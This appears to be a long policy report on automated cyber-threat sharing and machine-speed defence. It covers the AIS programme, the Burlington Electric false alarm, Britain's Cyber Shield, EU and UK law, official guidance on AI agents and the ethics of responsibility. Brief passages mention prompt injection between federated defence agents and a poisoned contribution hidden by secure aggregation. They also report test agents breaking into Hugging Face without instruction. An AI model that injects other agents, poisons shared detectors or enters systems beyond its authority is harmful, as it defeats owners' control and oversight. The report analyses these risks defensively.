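The government chose this design deliberately. The programme's defenders argue, in a passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *Advancing cybersecurity through automated indicator sharing* (2016), that a sharing service can have only two of volume, speed and validation. The government chose volume and speed for AIS, on the grounds that recipients would validate the indicators themselves. But a recipient often has less evidence than the sender. The haulage company's analyst could examine the infected machine, while the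 clerk's employer has only an address and a score, which in the early days was mostly the submitter's own.

The employer can't ask the analyst either, because AIS keeps submitters anonymous unless they choose otherwise. Victims might not report attacks without this protection, but it also prevents recipients from learning that one company's warnings are often wrong. AIS does check who connects. Participants must buy a digital certificate and sign a security agreement, and foreign companies must verify their identity through a US embassy. These checks keep out strangers, but an approved participant can still send a wrong warning, and so can an attacker who has taken over a participant's system.

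### The false alarm at Burlington Electric

On 29 December 2016 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI published a report on Russian hacking that listed 876 internet addresses for organisations to look for. Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, searched its systems and found that one laptop had contacted an address on the list. It isolated the laptop, which was not connected to the grid's control systems, and told the federal authorities. The next evening the *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid.

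They had not, and the *Post* corrected the story. On 2 January it reported that an employee checking a Yahoo email account had apparently triggered the alert. Ordinary people also used the listed address. The government's report had warned that some traffic to the addresses might be legitimate, but this had little effect once a match was found at an electricity company. The journalist Micah Lee later found that at least 367 of the addresses were, or had recently been, exit points for Tor, a network that anyone can use to browse anonymously.

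People published the list, searched the laptop and reported the match, so having a person at each step did not prevent the false alarm. Isolating one laptop during the investigation was a sensible precaution. The serious mistake was to treat contact with a listed address as proof of an intrusion.

The case also shows that an accurate indicator can still cause a false alarm. Attackers may have used the address, but ordinary people also used it when reading their email.

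### How one error becomes many

Suppose 5,000 organisations receive an indicator for an address and block it automatically. There is a 90% chance that attackers use the address, and if they do, then without the block they would use it to break into one recipient in every thousand. Blocking therefore prevents 4.5 break-ins on average.

| Who else uses the address | Recipients cut off from a service they need | Cut off per attack prevented |
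|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Customers of a payroll provider (2% of recipients) | 100 | 22 |
| Users of a webmail service (50% of recipients) | 2,500 | 556 |

A successful attack could easily do more harm than 22 organisations losing their payroll website for an hour. The webmail block is much harder to justify. Greater accuracy would barely help, because even if the indicator were certain to be right, the block would cut off 500 organisations for each attack it prevented. For shared addresses, knowing who else uses them matters more than improving the indicator's accuracy.

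Doubling the number of recipients would double both the harm and the benefit, so wide sharing does not make a block less worthwhile on average. But the mistakes all happen at once, so on the last working day of the month the payroll provider might hear from 100 customers who can't connect.

Each recipient could reduce the harm by checking its own recent traffic before blocking. In the payroll example, 4,900 recipients have never used the address and can block it immediately. The other 100 send the indicator to an analyst. This is a good use of an analyst's time because traffic to a listed address can mean either that staff need it or that the attacker is already inside, which is the distinction Burlington Electric had to make.

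Recipients may also want a second source to confirm a warning before they act. But security companies can include AIS indicators in their own products, so two feeds may contain the same analyst's mistake. AIS requires companies to keep its markings on the indicators they pass on, which helps recipients recognise copies. The markings do not help if the haulage company reports the address to two sharing bodies and both conceal its name.

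When a shared warning is wrong, the correction has to reach everyone who received the warning. AIS gives an updated indicator the same identification number as the original, so software can match the two. An organisation that copied only the address into its firewall could not match the update to its block, and without an expiry date the block could remain for months.

### How good are the warnings?

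Studies of threat feeds give some reason for caution. In 2020 Harm Griffioen, Tim Booij and Christian Doerr published an evaluation of 24 free feeds, most of which they had followed for 14 months. They found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them, and that blocking the listed addresses could cut off many harmless services.

Paying for a feed does not necessarily solve these problems. In the same year, Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading commercial providers and found almost no overlap between their indicators. Even for 22 hacking groups that both providers tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4%. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, the second provider listed it about a month after the first. A recipient can therefore rarely use one feed to check another, although the low overlap does not prove that either feed is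 wrong, since each may cover a different part of the threat.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds. These customers mostly judged feeds informally and cared more about saving their analysts' time than about how many threats a feed covered.

If attackers have typically been using an address for 20 days before it appears in shared data, an hour's review adds only about 0.2% to the delay. Saving time is therefore a weak reason to skip review for most indicators, although the few that arrive within minutes of an attack may be the most valuable.

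The stronger objection to human review is the volume of shared data. AIS shared about 10.3 million indicators and defensive measures in 2024, or about 28,000 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would require about 195 analysts on duty at all times. A sharing body could instead have software pick out addresses that many organisations use and send only those to a person. Checking them centrally would also mean that each recipient didn't have to repeat the work.

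The volume figure comes from a 2025 audit by the DHS inspector general, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. It shows how dependent AIS has become on a few contributors.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
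| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Sharing collapsed in 2022 because one federal contributor that had supplied about 9 million items left. It recovered in 2024 mostly because of one private security platform, which provided 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one. The platform passes on what its customers contribute, so its indicators may come from many organisations. But if 1% of the roughly 4 million items it added to the open collection were wrong, that would be about 40,000 bad warnings from a single source.

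The auditors measured volume, participation and compliance with the law, but not how many indicators were wrong. Private participants they spoke to called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants they approached gave any feedback, and none of the 10 was a federal agency. Auditors had already questioned the quality of the threat information in earlier reports. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving overall quality, even though it reported more participants.

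### Britain's Cyber Shield

AIS distributes warnings and leaves recipients to decide what to do. Britain's planned Cyber Shield would go further: its AI agents would exchange what they learn and act on it. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend against attacks in real time. In July 2026, the NCSC said the shield would need functions such as real-time sharing between organisations to detect and contain attackers, and automatic blocking of malicious domains on a national scale (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*).

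The agents would be "federated", meaning that organisations run their own agents and connect them securely. Accounts of the plan differ on who would control them. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the organisations that own the systems would control the agents. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* says the agents could act either under an organisation's authority or in national operations "on behalf of the UK", and that owners, government bodies or regulators might set the agents' operating limits.

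If the clerk's employer sets the limits, it can bar its agent from blocking the payroll provider without approval. But the employer may have no veto if a government body can order a national block, and that decision needs a named official who can reverse it at any hour.

Even when each organisation controls its own agent, both may rely on a judgement that neither has checked. For example, an agent at the haulage company could send a warning that the employer's agent accepts within seconds. A secure connection proves who sent the warning, but it doesn't prove that the warning is correct. If agents exchange free text rather than fixed fields, an attacker who controls one could also use prompt injection on the others. It would be safer for the receiving agent to treat every outside warning as evidence and apply its owner's action envelope.

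Practitioners' published doubts are mostly about delivery. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old systems and slow patching would prevent many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. He also asked for more detail on data quality and governance, because Cyber Shield could amplify existing problems if either is poor. Kevin Marriott of Immersive wanted to know what would happen to all the weaknesses the agents found. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said weak passwords and misconfiguration compromise organisations more often than sophisticated AI attacks do. Pete Luban of AttackIQ said the biggest challenge is getting government and industry to share intelligence that others can trust and use.

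All four work for security companies, but their doubts are plausible, and the NCSC itself expects "significant delivery challenges". Luban's point is the most relevant to oversight, because an organisation that doesn't trust another's warnings will either ignore them or review each one, and either response would defeat the purpose of a fast national system.

Little of the full system exists yet. The Record reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. Some functions still need significant research, and the July plan had no timeline. The NCSC intends to start with network defenders in government and critical sectors. A chapter on the future of cyber defence in its annual review (NCSC's *Cyber Shield*, 2026) describes a programme "to build" agentic detection, analysis and response.

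A simpler form of national blocking is already in use. *NCSC launches Share and Defend capability* (Say) describes how the NCSC gives lists of malicious domains and web addresses to internet and communications providers, which can then block access for their customers. This can protect small organisations that have no security staff. But if a list contains a mistake, the clerk's employer may find nothing wrong in its own logs, because the provider is doing the blocking.

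### The legal basis for sharing

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat indicators with the government or each other. The Act also authorises companies to monitor for threats and operate defensive measures, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

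The Act requires companies to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to a threat, but its liability protection does not depend on the indicator being correct. This encourages companies to share indicators before they are certain of them. It also means the haulage company would probably not have to compensate the clerk's employer for an honest mistake.

The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that Congress revived it that November, until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for four days. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the renewal signed on 3 February applied retroactively from the original expiry. Companies that had shared data during the gaps therefore regained protection, but they could not have counted on this when they decided to share.

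A further stopgap extended the cyber information-sharing law to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another short extension as part of a bill to fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

Members of both parties support a longer renewal, and banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked the renewal because he wants to add a ban on government pressure over online speech. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

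The lapses seem to have disrupted sharing less than one might expect. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also wants the law to cover newer threats, such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by collecting its answers.

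The EU has no equivalent general immunity. Its NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for important organisations, requires member states to let them exchange indicators voluntarily. Organisations must tell the authorities when they join a sharing arrangement, so a regulator can learn who participates but not necessarily what they block. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, adds a voluntary European alert system built from national "cyber hubs" and cross-border hubs that link at least three countries. The hubs could check indicators once for many recipients if governments gave them enough staff.

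European organisations must also consider data protection, because a network address can identify a person. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing internet address was personal data for a website operator that had legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. Sharing the address of an attacker's server is usually easy to justify, but an organisation needs a much stronger reason to share the clerk's address and the times of each connection.

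Pseudonymising data, for example by replacing names with codes, may change the recipient's duties more than the sender's. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify anyone. The organisation that collected the data must still tell the people it describes who might receive it. A sharing body that can't identify those people is less of a threat to their privacy, but it also has no way to tell them about a mistake.

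### Sharing less, and checking less

The simplest way for organisations to try to cooperate without handing over their data is to exchange a hash of each internet address, which is a fixed code computed from the address. This protects very little, because the older and still common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer that tries a billion a second could test them all in under five seconds and find the one that produces the code.

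Encrypted matching, or private set intersection, is much stronger. In one version, the two companies turn each address into a number h, and each scrambles its numbers with a secret key. They swap the results and apply their own keys to each other's numbers. The order of the keys makes no difference:

(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

Here a and b are the two secret keys, and the companies do the arithmetic in a number system where working backwards is impractical. An address on both lists becomes the same scrambled number, so the companies can find the addresses they share without revealing the rest.

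Keeping the lists secret protects them but also makes them hard to check. A company could add addresses it had never seen to its own list to find out whether the other company had them. Unless the companies agree to reveal more, an analyst learns from a match that both lists contain the payroll provider, but not why.

Federated learning lets companies improve a shared detector without exchanging indicators. Each company trains a copy on its own data and sends a coordinator only the resulting changes to the detector. The coordinator averages the changes and returns an improved version. However, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in 2019 that an observer could sometimes reconstruct the original training examples from such changes.

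A technique called secure aggregation addresses this by letting the coordinator see only the sum of all the changes, but it also hides sabotage. Suppose ten companies are adjusting how much weight the detector gives a certain sign of attack. Nine send +2, and the tenth, which an attacker controls, sends −8. The average is +1, half what it should be. A coordinator who could see each contribution would notice the −8. With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only a total of 10, the same total as if ten honest companies had each sent +1.

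| Method | What others receive | What an auditor can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary indicators | The address and its context | Which warning caused a block, and often who passed it on |
| Encrypted matching | Only the matches | That a match occurred, but not whether the lists were honest |
| Federated learning | Changes to a detector | Which company sent an unusual change, but rarely which event led to it |
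| Federated learning with secure aggregation | The sum of the changes | Whether the final detector works, but not who damaged it |

Cryptography can recover some of this. A company can prove that its change lies within an agreed range without revealing the change itself. This would rule out the −8 but not a smaller, more gradual distortion. The proofs also take extra computing time.

Plain indicators are usually better for automatic blocking. The address of an attacker's server is rarely sensitive, and an analyst who has to undo a bad block needs to know where the indicator came from. The private methods suit data about staff and customers, provided the result only raises an alert. If companies let a jointly trained detector isolate machines, each could keep a sealed record of what it contributed, for an auditor to open after a serious mistake. But each company would then have to keep its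 staff's data for longer, and the auditor would also be able to read it.

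## What do law and official guidance require now?

Suppose the clerk's payroll provider runs its own defence software. At two in the morning on the last working day of the month, the software mistakes an approved data migration for an attack. Without anyone's approval, it isolates the server that receives payroll files, and for several hours no customer can send one.

Few laws require anyone to approve an automated defensive action in advance. More of them require providers to keep records, report outages or explain decisions afterwards. Official guidance calls for prior approval more often, but most of it is not legally binding.

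### Security law

EU security law encourages fast isolation. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to design network connections that they can cut instantly. It also lists automatic isolation of affected systems as one way to contain an attack. If the payroll provider were a bank, it could cite DORA to defend its decision to automate isolation, but not to defend a mistaken isolation.

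DORA and the NIS2 directive require senior managers to approve and oversee the organisation's security measures, but neither requires a person to approve each containment action. Under NIS2, those managers can be liable for failures.

If defence software isolates a system by mistake, the outage may still have to be reported. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises, among other things, the availability of a service, and the definition does not require an attacker. An online payroll service may count as a cloud provider, and an incident at a cloud provider is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The provider would then have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. It would struggle to write that report without a log of what the software did and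 why.

### Does Article 14 of the EU AI Act apply?

Article 14 is the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. It covers only "high-risk" AI systems, whose makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
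- disregard, override or reverse that output
- bring the system to a safe stop

These requirements do not include approving each action beforehand. A supervisor who can veto or reverse an isolation in time could probably satisfy Article 14. The legislators required prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Because they wrote that rule for one kind of system, they probably did not intend it to apply to others.

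The payroll provider's software is almost certainly not high-risk. If it is a playbook, it may not count as AI under the Act, whose recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. If it uses machine learning, the closest high-risk category is "safety components" in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supply. Recital 55 states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify, and gives water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as examples of components that do. Security software that can disconnect a whole data centre from its customers is therefore not high-risk, even though the centre's fire-alarm controller can be.

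That exclusion is not entirely secure, because it rests on a recital. Recitals do not bind on their own, although courts use them to interpret the articles, as the online guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition in the articles. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that wrongly isolated a substation might meet the second test, whatever its maker intended.

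The word "solely" is also open to interpretation. A product that monitors a waterworks for both intruders and dangerous pressure has a safety purpose as well as a security one. A tool that also evaluates staff could be high-risk under the separate employment category.

No court is likely to settle these questions soon, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

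| Kind of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

A grace period could further delay the effect of the new requirements. If a maker lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Defence software changes constantly, so the length of the delay will depend largely on whether a new detection model counts as a significant change.

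In the meantime, under amendments that took effect on 27 July, the Act requires organisations that use AI at any risk level to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Act will require much more of people who oversee high-risk systems, who will need competence, training and authority.

The Act's right to an explanation would not help the clerk either. It covers significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems, but not those in the critical-infrastructure category. Even if a court classified some defence software as a safety component, a customer the software cut off could not use this right to find out why.

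### When is an automatic block a decision about a person?

Data protection law can protect people whom the AI Act leaves out. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Disabling one customer's account because the logins look fraudulent is a decision about an individual, so the rule can apply. It does not apply to isolating the payroll server, even if that inconveniences many customers, because that is not a decision about any individual.

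Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what the human reviewer does. Under European regulators' guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and gives more than token approval. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. An employer could face the same finding if its SOC analyst approves every account suspension with one click.

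The effect must also be serious. The factors in the guidelines include how strongly a decision affects someone's circumstances and for how long. A ten-minute block on a shopping account would probably not qualify, but a sole trader losing access for a week to the platform they are paid through might well.

The GDPR allows even a significant automatic block if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Its recitals mention the security and reliability of a service as a possible purpose of such a law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The software may therefore act first, and a human may review the case later.

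However, the GDPR generally gives organisations one month to answer such requests. A clerk with a nine o'clock deadline needs an answer much sooner, so an organisation can comply with the law and still respond after the override window has closed.

The company that makes the decision may also be different from the one that blocks the account. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it. By analogy, a security company that scores individuals for fraud might be making the decision when its clients block anyone above a threshold. The court has not considered a security case of this kind.

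A person affected by such a decision can ask how the company reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, not just a complex formula. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. This could help defenders who fear that a full explanation would teach attackers how to avoid detection.

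Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive. It allows most significant automated decisions if the person affected can learn of the decision, object to it and get a human to intervene. It sets tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records.

### What official guidance asks for

In their May 2026 paper on AI agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the Five Eyes countries go further than these laws. They ask for human approval before high-impact actions, and they also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Isolating a server that thousands of customers depend on is not low-risk, so on a strict reading the provider should not have given an agent that power at all.

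The paper's detailed advice is more flexible. It lists several points at which people can exercise control, including interrupting a task and auditing or reversing it afterwards. It suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of agents checked less than a single agent did, which is a reason for caution about relying on agents to approve one another.

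The paper also focuses on agents built on large language models, so most of its advice does not cover ordinary playbooks, even though a playbook could isolate the same server with the same effect on customers.

Britain's NCSC helped write the paper and has since published its own advice. In May it told teams to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that formal guidance will replace the NCSC's interim advice of 20 August.

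According to Turner, the August advice distinguishes people in, on and out of the loop and makes the choice depend on what could go wrong, so it does not always require prior approval. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants human oversight, technically enforced limits and named people responsible for the agent. It also suggests trying agents during office hours before letting them run at night or at weekends. Under that approach, the provider's software would have had to work well during the day before it could isolate anything at two in the morning.

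The US standards agency, NIST, mostly leaves the choice to each organisation. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), it asks organisations to define how people oversee an AI system and to assign responsibility for switching it off. A draft companion to its cyber-security framework, published in December 2025, covers the use of AI in cyber defence among other topics. NIST's older catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has an entry for automatic responses to suspicious events. This control works much like a simple action envelope, in that the organisation chooses in advance the least disruptive actions that would be effective, and the system takes them and notifies named staff.

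Guidance on industrial control systems is stricter because mistakes can injure people. In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber-security agency and several partners published principles for using AI in these systems. The principles hold people responsible for safety and recommend keeping a human in the loop for important decisions. They also advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions, and that plant operators should be able to bypass or replace a failing AI without stopping the plant.

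| Guidance | Who has to follow it | What it would mean for the payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes paper | Nobody | An agent should get approval before isolating it |
| NCSC's August advice | Nobody | The provider assesses the risk, then decides whether a person must approve |
| NIST's AI framework | Nobody | The provider defines its own oversight and names who can switch the software off |
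| NIST's SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, though the automatic-response control is an optional extra | The provider may choose isolation in advance |
| Principles for industrial systems | Nobody | Not applicable, but a waterworks should keep people in charge of safety |

Guidance can still have legal effects. A customer can write it into a contract. If a provider ignores the advice of six government agencies, a court might ask why when deciding whether the provider took reasonable care. The Five Eyes paper carries a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice.

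### Military systems

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on autonomous weapons, does not cover cyber defence. Its 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, as the 2012 version did. The directive requires the weapons it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

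Orders, rules of engagement and the law of war instead govern military cyber defence. US joint doctrine separates internal defensive measures, which a unit takes on the network it is defending, from response actions, which it takes outside that network without permission from the affected system's owner. Internal measures generally run under standing orders, so automatically isolating a military server can fall within authority a commander has already given. A response action needs a specific, coordinated order. The US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

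The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not fill any gap in Europe's rules for those uses.

### When the effects leave the network

The payroll provider can generally isolate its own server without breaking computer-crime law. However, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access and has no exception for a victim whose software breaks into the attacker's machine to delete stolen files. US law on defensive measures similarly protects companies that act on their own systems, or on others' systems with consent, but not those that substantially harm someone else's. The machine the attacker is using may also belong to another victim in another country, whose law would apply as well.

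These offences depend on a person's state of mind. The main American ones require someone to act intentionally or knowingly, which is hard to show if an agent devised the counter-attack on its own. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also covers someone who commits an unauthorised act and is reckless about whether it will impair a computer. That might include a manager who gave an agent broad powers and ignored an obvious risk, though prosecutors would still have to show who committed the act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, not defending anything, but the break-in showed that software can enter another company's systems without being told to.

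Civil liability depends less on intent. The clerk's employer would first seek compensation under its contract with the payroll provider, which may cap the amount. The EU's new product liability rules, for products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its maker liable for defects without proof of fault. But they entitle individuals to compensation for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so they would not cover a company's late payroll.

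States can also be responsible without intending harm. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often treat as a statement of customary law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. According to the commission's commentary, intent matters only if the particular obligation requires it. If a ministry's defence agent unlawfully disrupted a hospital abroad, the state could not escape responsibility by arguing that the software made the choice.

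A private company's action usually counts as the state's own only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. Britain's planned Cyber Shield could make private and state action harder to distinguish, because a company's agent might act on a national order. States may also have a duty not to knowingly let anyone use their territory to harm other states, but they disagree about how far this duty binds them in cyberspace.

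Automatic retaliation is particularly hard to fit into these rules. A state that takes countermeasures must aim them at the state responsible and must normally call on it to stop first, although it can take urgent measures without doing so. Software that responds within milliseconds is unlikely to identify who is behind an attack.

The UN's 2015 norms of responsible state behaviour are voluntary and rely heavily on human intent. Under one, states should not support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure"; under another, they should not "knowingly" allow wrongful acts from their territory. An automatic isolation that accidentally cut off a neighbouring country's grid operator would breach neither. The NCSC's August advice offers a small practical remedy by recommending that an agent's outside traffic be easy to trace to its owner, so that the neighbour could at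 least contact someone.

### Do the rules assume that a person decides?

Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that nearly all cyber-security and AI governance assumes a person is available to make the decision when a consequential action happens. They divide this premise into four assumptions, and they think machine-speed defence violates all of them. Current law and official guidance support some of these assumptions more than others.

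| Assumption | Rules that fit it | Rules that allow control by design |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes an accountable decision | Approval of high-impact actions in the Five Eyes paper | Managers' advance approval of measures under NIS2 and DORA |
| Escalation is a human procedure | Orders for US military response actions | Instant disconnection under DORA; preselected responses in SP 800-53 |
| Transparency happens during the decision | Article 14's demand that overseers can interpret output | Logs, incident reports and GDPR explanations, which come afterwards |
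| Responsibility follows territory and attributable intent | UN norms on knowing or intentional conduct | State responsibility without a general need for intent |

Their evidence does not fully support the claim. They compare initiatives of the G7, the OECD and the UN, none of which is a binding law on AI, and do not analyse DORA, NIS2, the GDPR or the EU AI Act. They base the central premise on a paper about AI in health care that Yazdinejad also co-wrote. They also say that NIST's AI framework assumes a traceable decision-maker at the time of action, but the framework describes arrangements between people and AI that range from fully manual to fully autonomous.

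Their own example, the electricity grid, contains a strong counterexample. EU rules require grid operators to disconnect some customers automatically if the grid's frequency falls too low, starting at 49 hertz in continental Europe, where the normal level is 50. Nobody approves the disconnection at the time, but engineers and regulators agree beforehand on the thresholds and how much demand to cut.

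Yazdinejad and colleagues could reply that this is a fixed rule, and their definition of agentic defence explicitly excludes fixed playbooks. That reply is fair, but it supports a narrower claim. Frequency is easy to measure and the response is known in advance, whereas an agent that weighs several responses to an intruder may do something its designers did not foresee. The Five Eyes agencies also accept that governance designed for human actors does not always work well for AI agents. Existing law lets people set limits in advance but gives very little guidance on how tight those limits should be for software that chooses its own response.

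The most serious gap concerns actions that have effects across borders. The EU's 2024 cyber-security code for cross-border electricity flows requires joint risk assessments and the sharing of information about attacks, but it does not settle which systems a company's software may isolate when doing so affects a neighbour. Outside such arrangements, a private operator may have no clear duty to warn a foreign neighbour before its software cuts a shared connection.

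## What would an ethical framework have to specify?

Suppose a hospital's head of security approves a rule that lets software disable a staff account at once if two signs suggest it has been stolen. Eight months later, the software mistakenly disables a nurse's account in the middle of a night shift, and a patient's medicine is late. The head of security was asleep and had never heard of the nurse. The law may determine who pays, but that leaves open whether someone who approved only a general type of act can be morally responsible for a particular one they never saw.

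### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a learning machine does. On this view, people are responsible for an act only if they know the particular facts, can decide freely and have alternatives to choose from. With ordinary machines, someone usually meets these conditions. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because you could not have expected it.

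A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings. Matthias adds that a system which learns by trial and error must make errors to improve, and that nobody can supervise a machine that works too fast for people to follow. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility, where nobody has enough control to be justly blamed.

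If the hospital's rule is a playbook, there is hardly any gap, because the head of security could have read it and seen that it would catch people working unusual shifts. A gap is more plausible if the detector has been retraining itself on the hospital's logins since March and now reacts to something it ignored in the spring.

Even then, the head of security could have known that some lockouts would be wrong. Suppose tests suggested about two a month. Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind, because knowing that most lifts work well does not tell us who is responsible when one fails. That seems right about the nurse's lockout, which nobody chose. But the head of security chose to accept that rate of wrong lockouts, and is responsible for whether the wards had another way to open medicine charts.

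The claim that we cannot do without the machine is also less convincing here. The hospital may need automatic defence, but it does not have to let the software disable accounts on wards.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans must keep such control but nobody had defined it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition. It argues that having a person present is not enough, since that person may only press a button when a light comes on. It also argues that a person does not always have to decide at the time. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for having decided to drink before driving.

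Their account has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

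For an account lockout, tracking raises three questions:

- If a thief were using the account, would the software disable it?
- If the nurse were using it at an unusual hour, would the software leave it alone?
- If disabling it would endanger a patient, would the software do something else?

Testing a detector on past logins helps answer the questions about the thief and the nurse, but not the one about the patient, because software could identify every theft correctly and still have no information about who needs an account urgently. The software may also have learned to recognise night work instead of theft, much as the classifier learned to recognise snow.

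The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

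The same could happen at the hospital. The supplier's engineers may know that the detector misjudges staff who cover unfamiliar shifts, but think the settings are for the customer to decide. The head of security accepts responsibility but has seen only an overall accuracy figure, so the necessary understanding is split between them.

The account therefore suggests that the head of security can be responsible for the nurse's lockout if they understood in March what the rule would do to people in the nurse's position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that designers should not make it unduly difficult for users to check a system, so the supplier should provide error rates for different shifts and types of contract.

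An organisation can also gain control by changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane. The hospital could give each ward an emergency login that opens medicine charts and records every use. The software would still misjudge the nurse, but the mistake would do much less harm.

The account does not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, except that the standard depends on the setting and should be higher in health care than in a shop. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio work towards design requirements for tracking, but they consider cars that switch between a driver and an autopilot.

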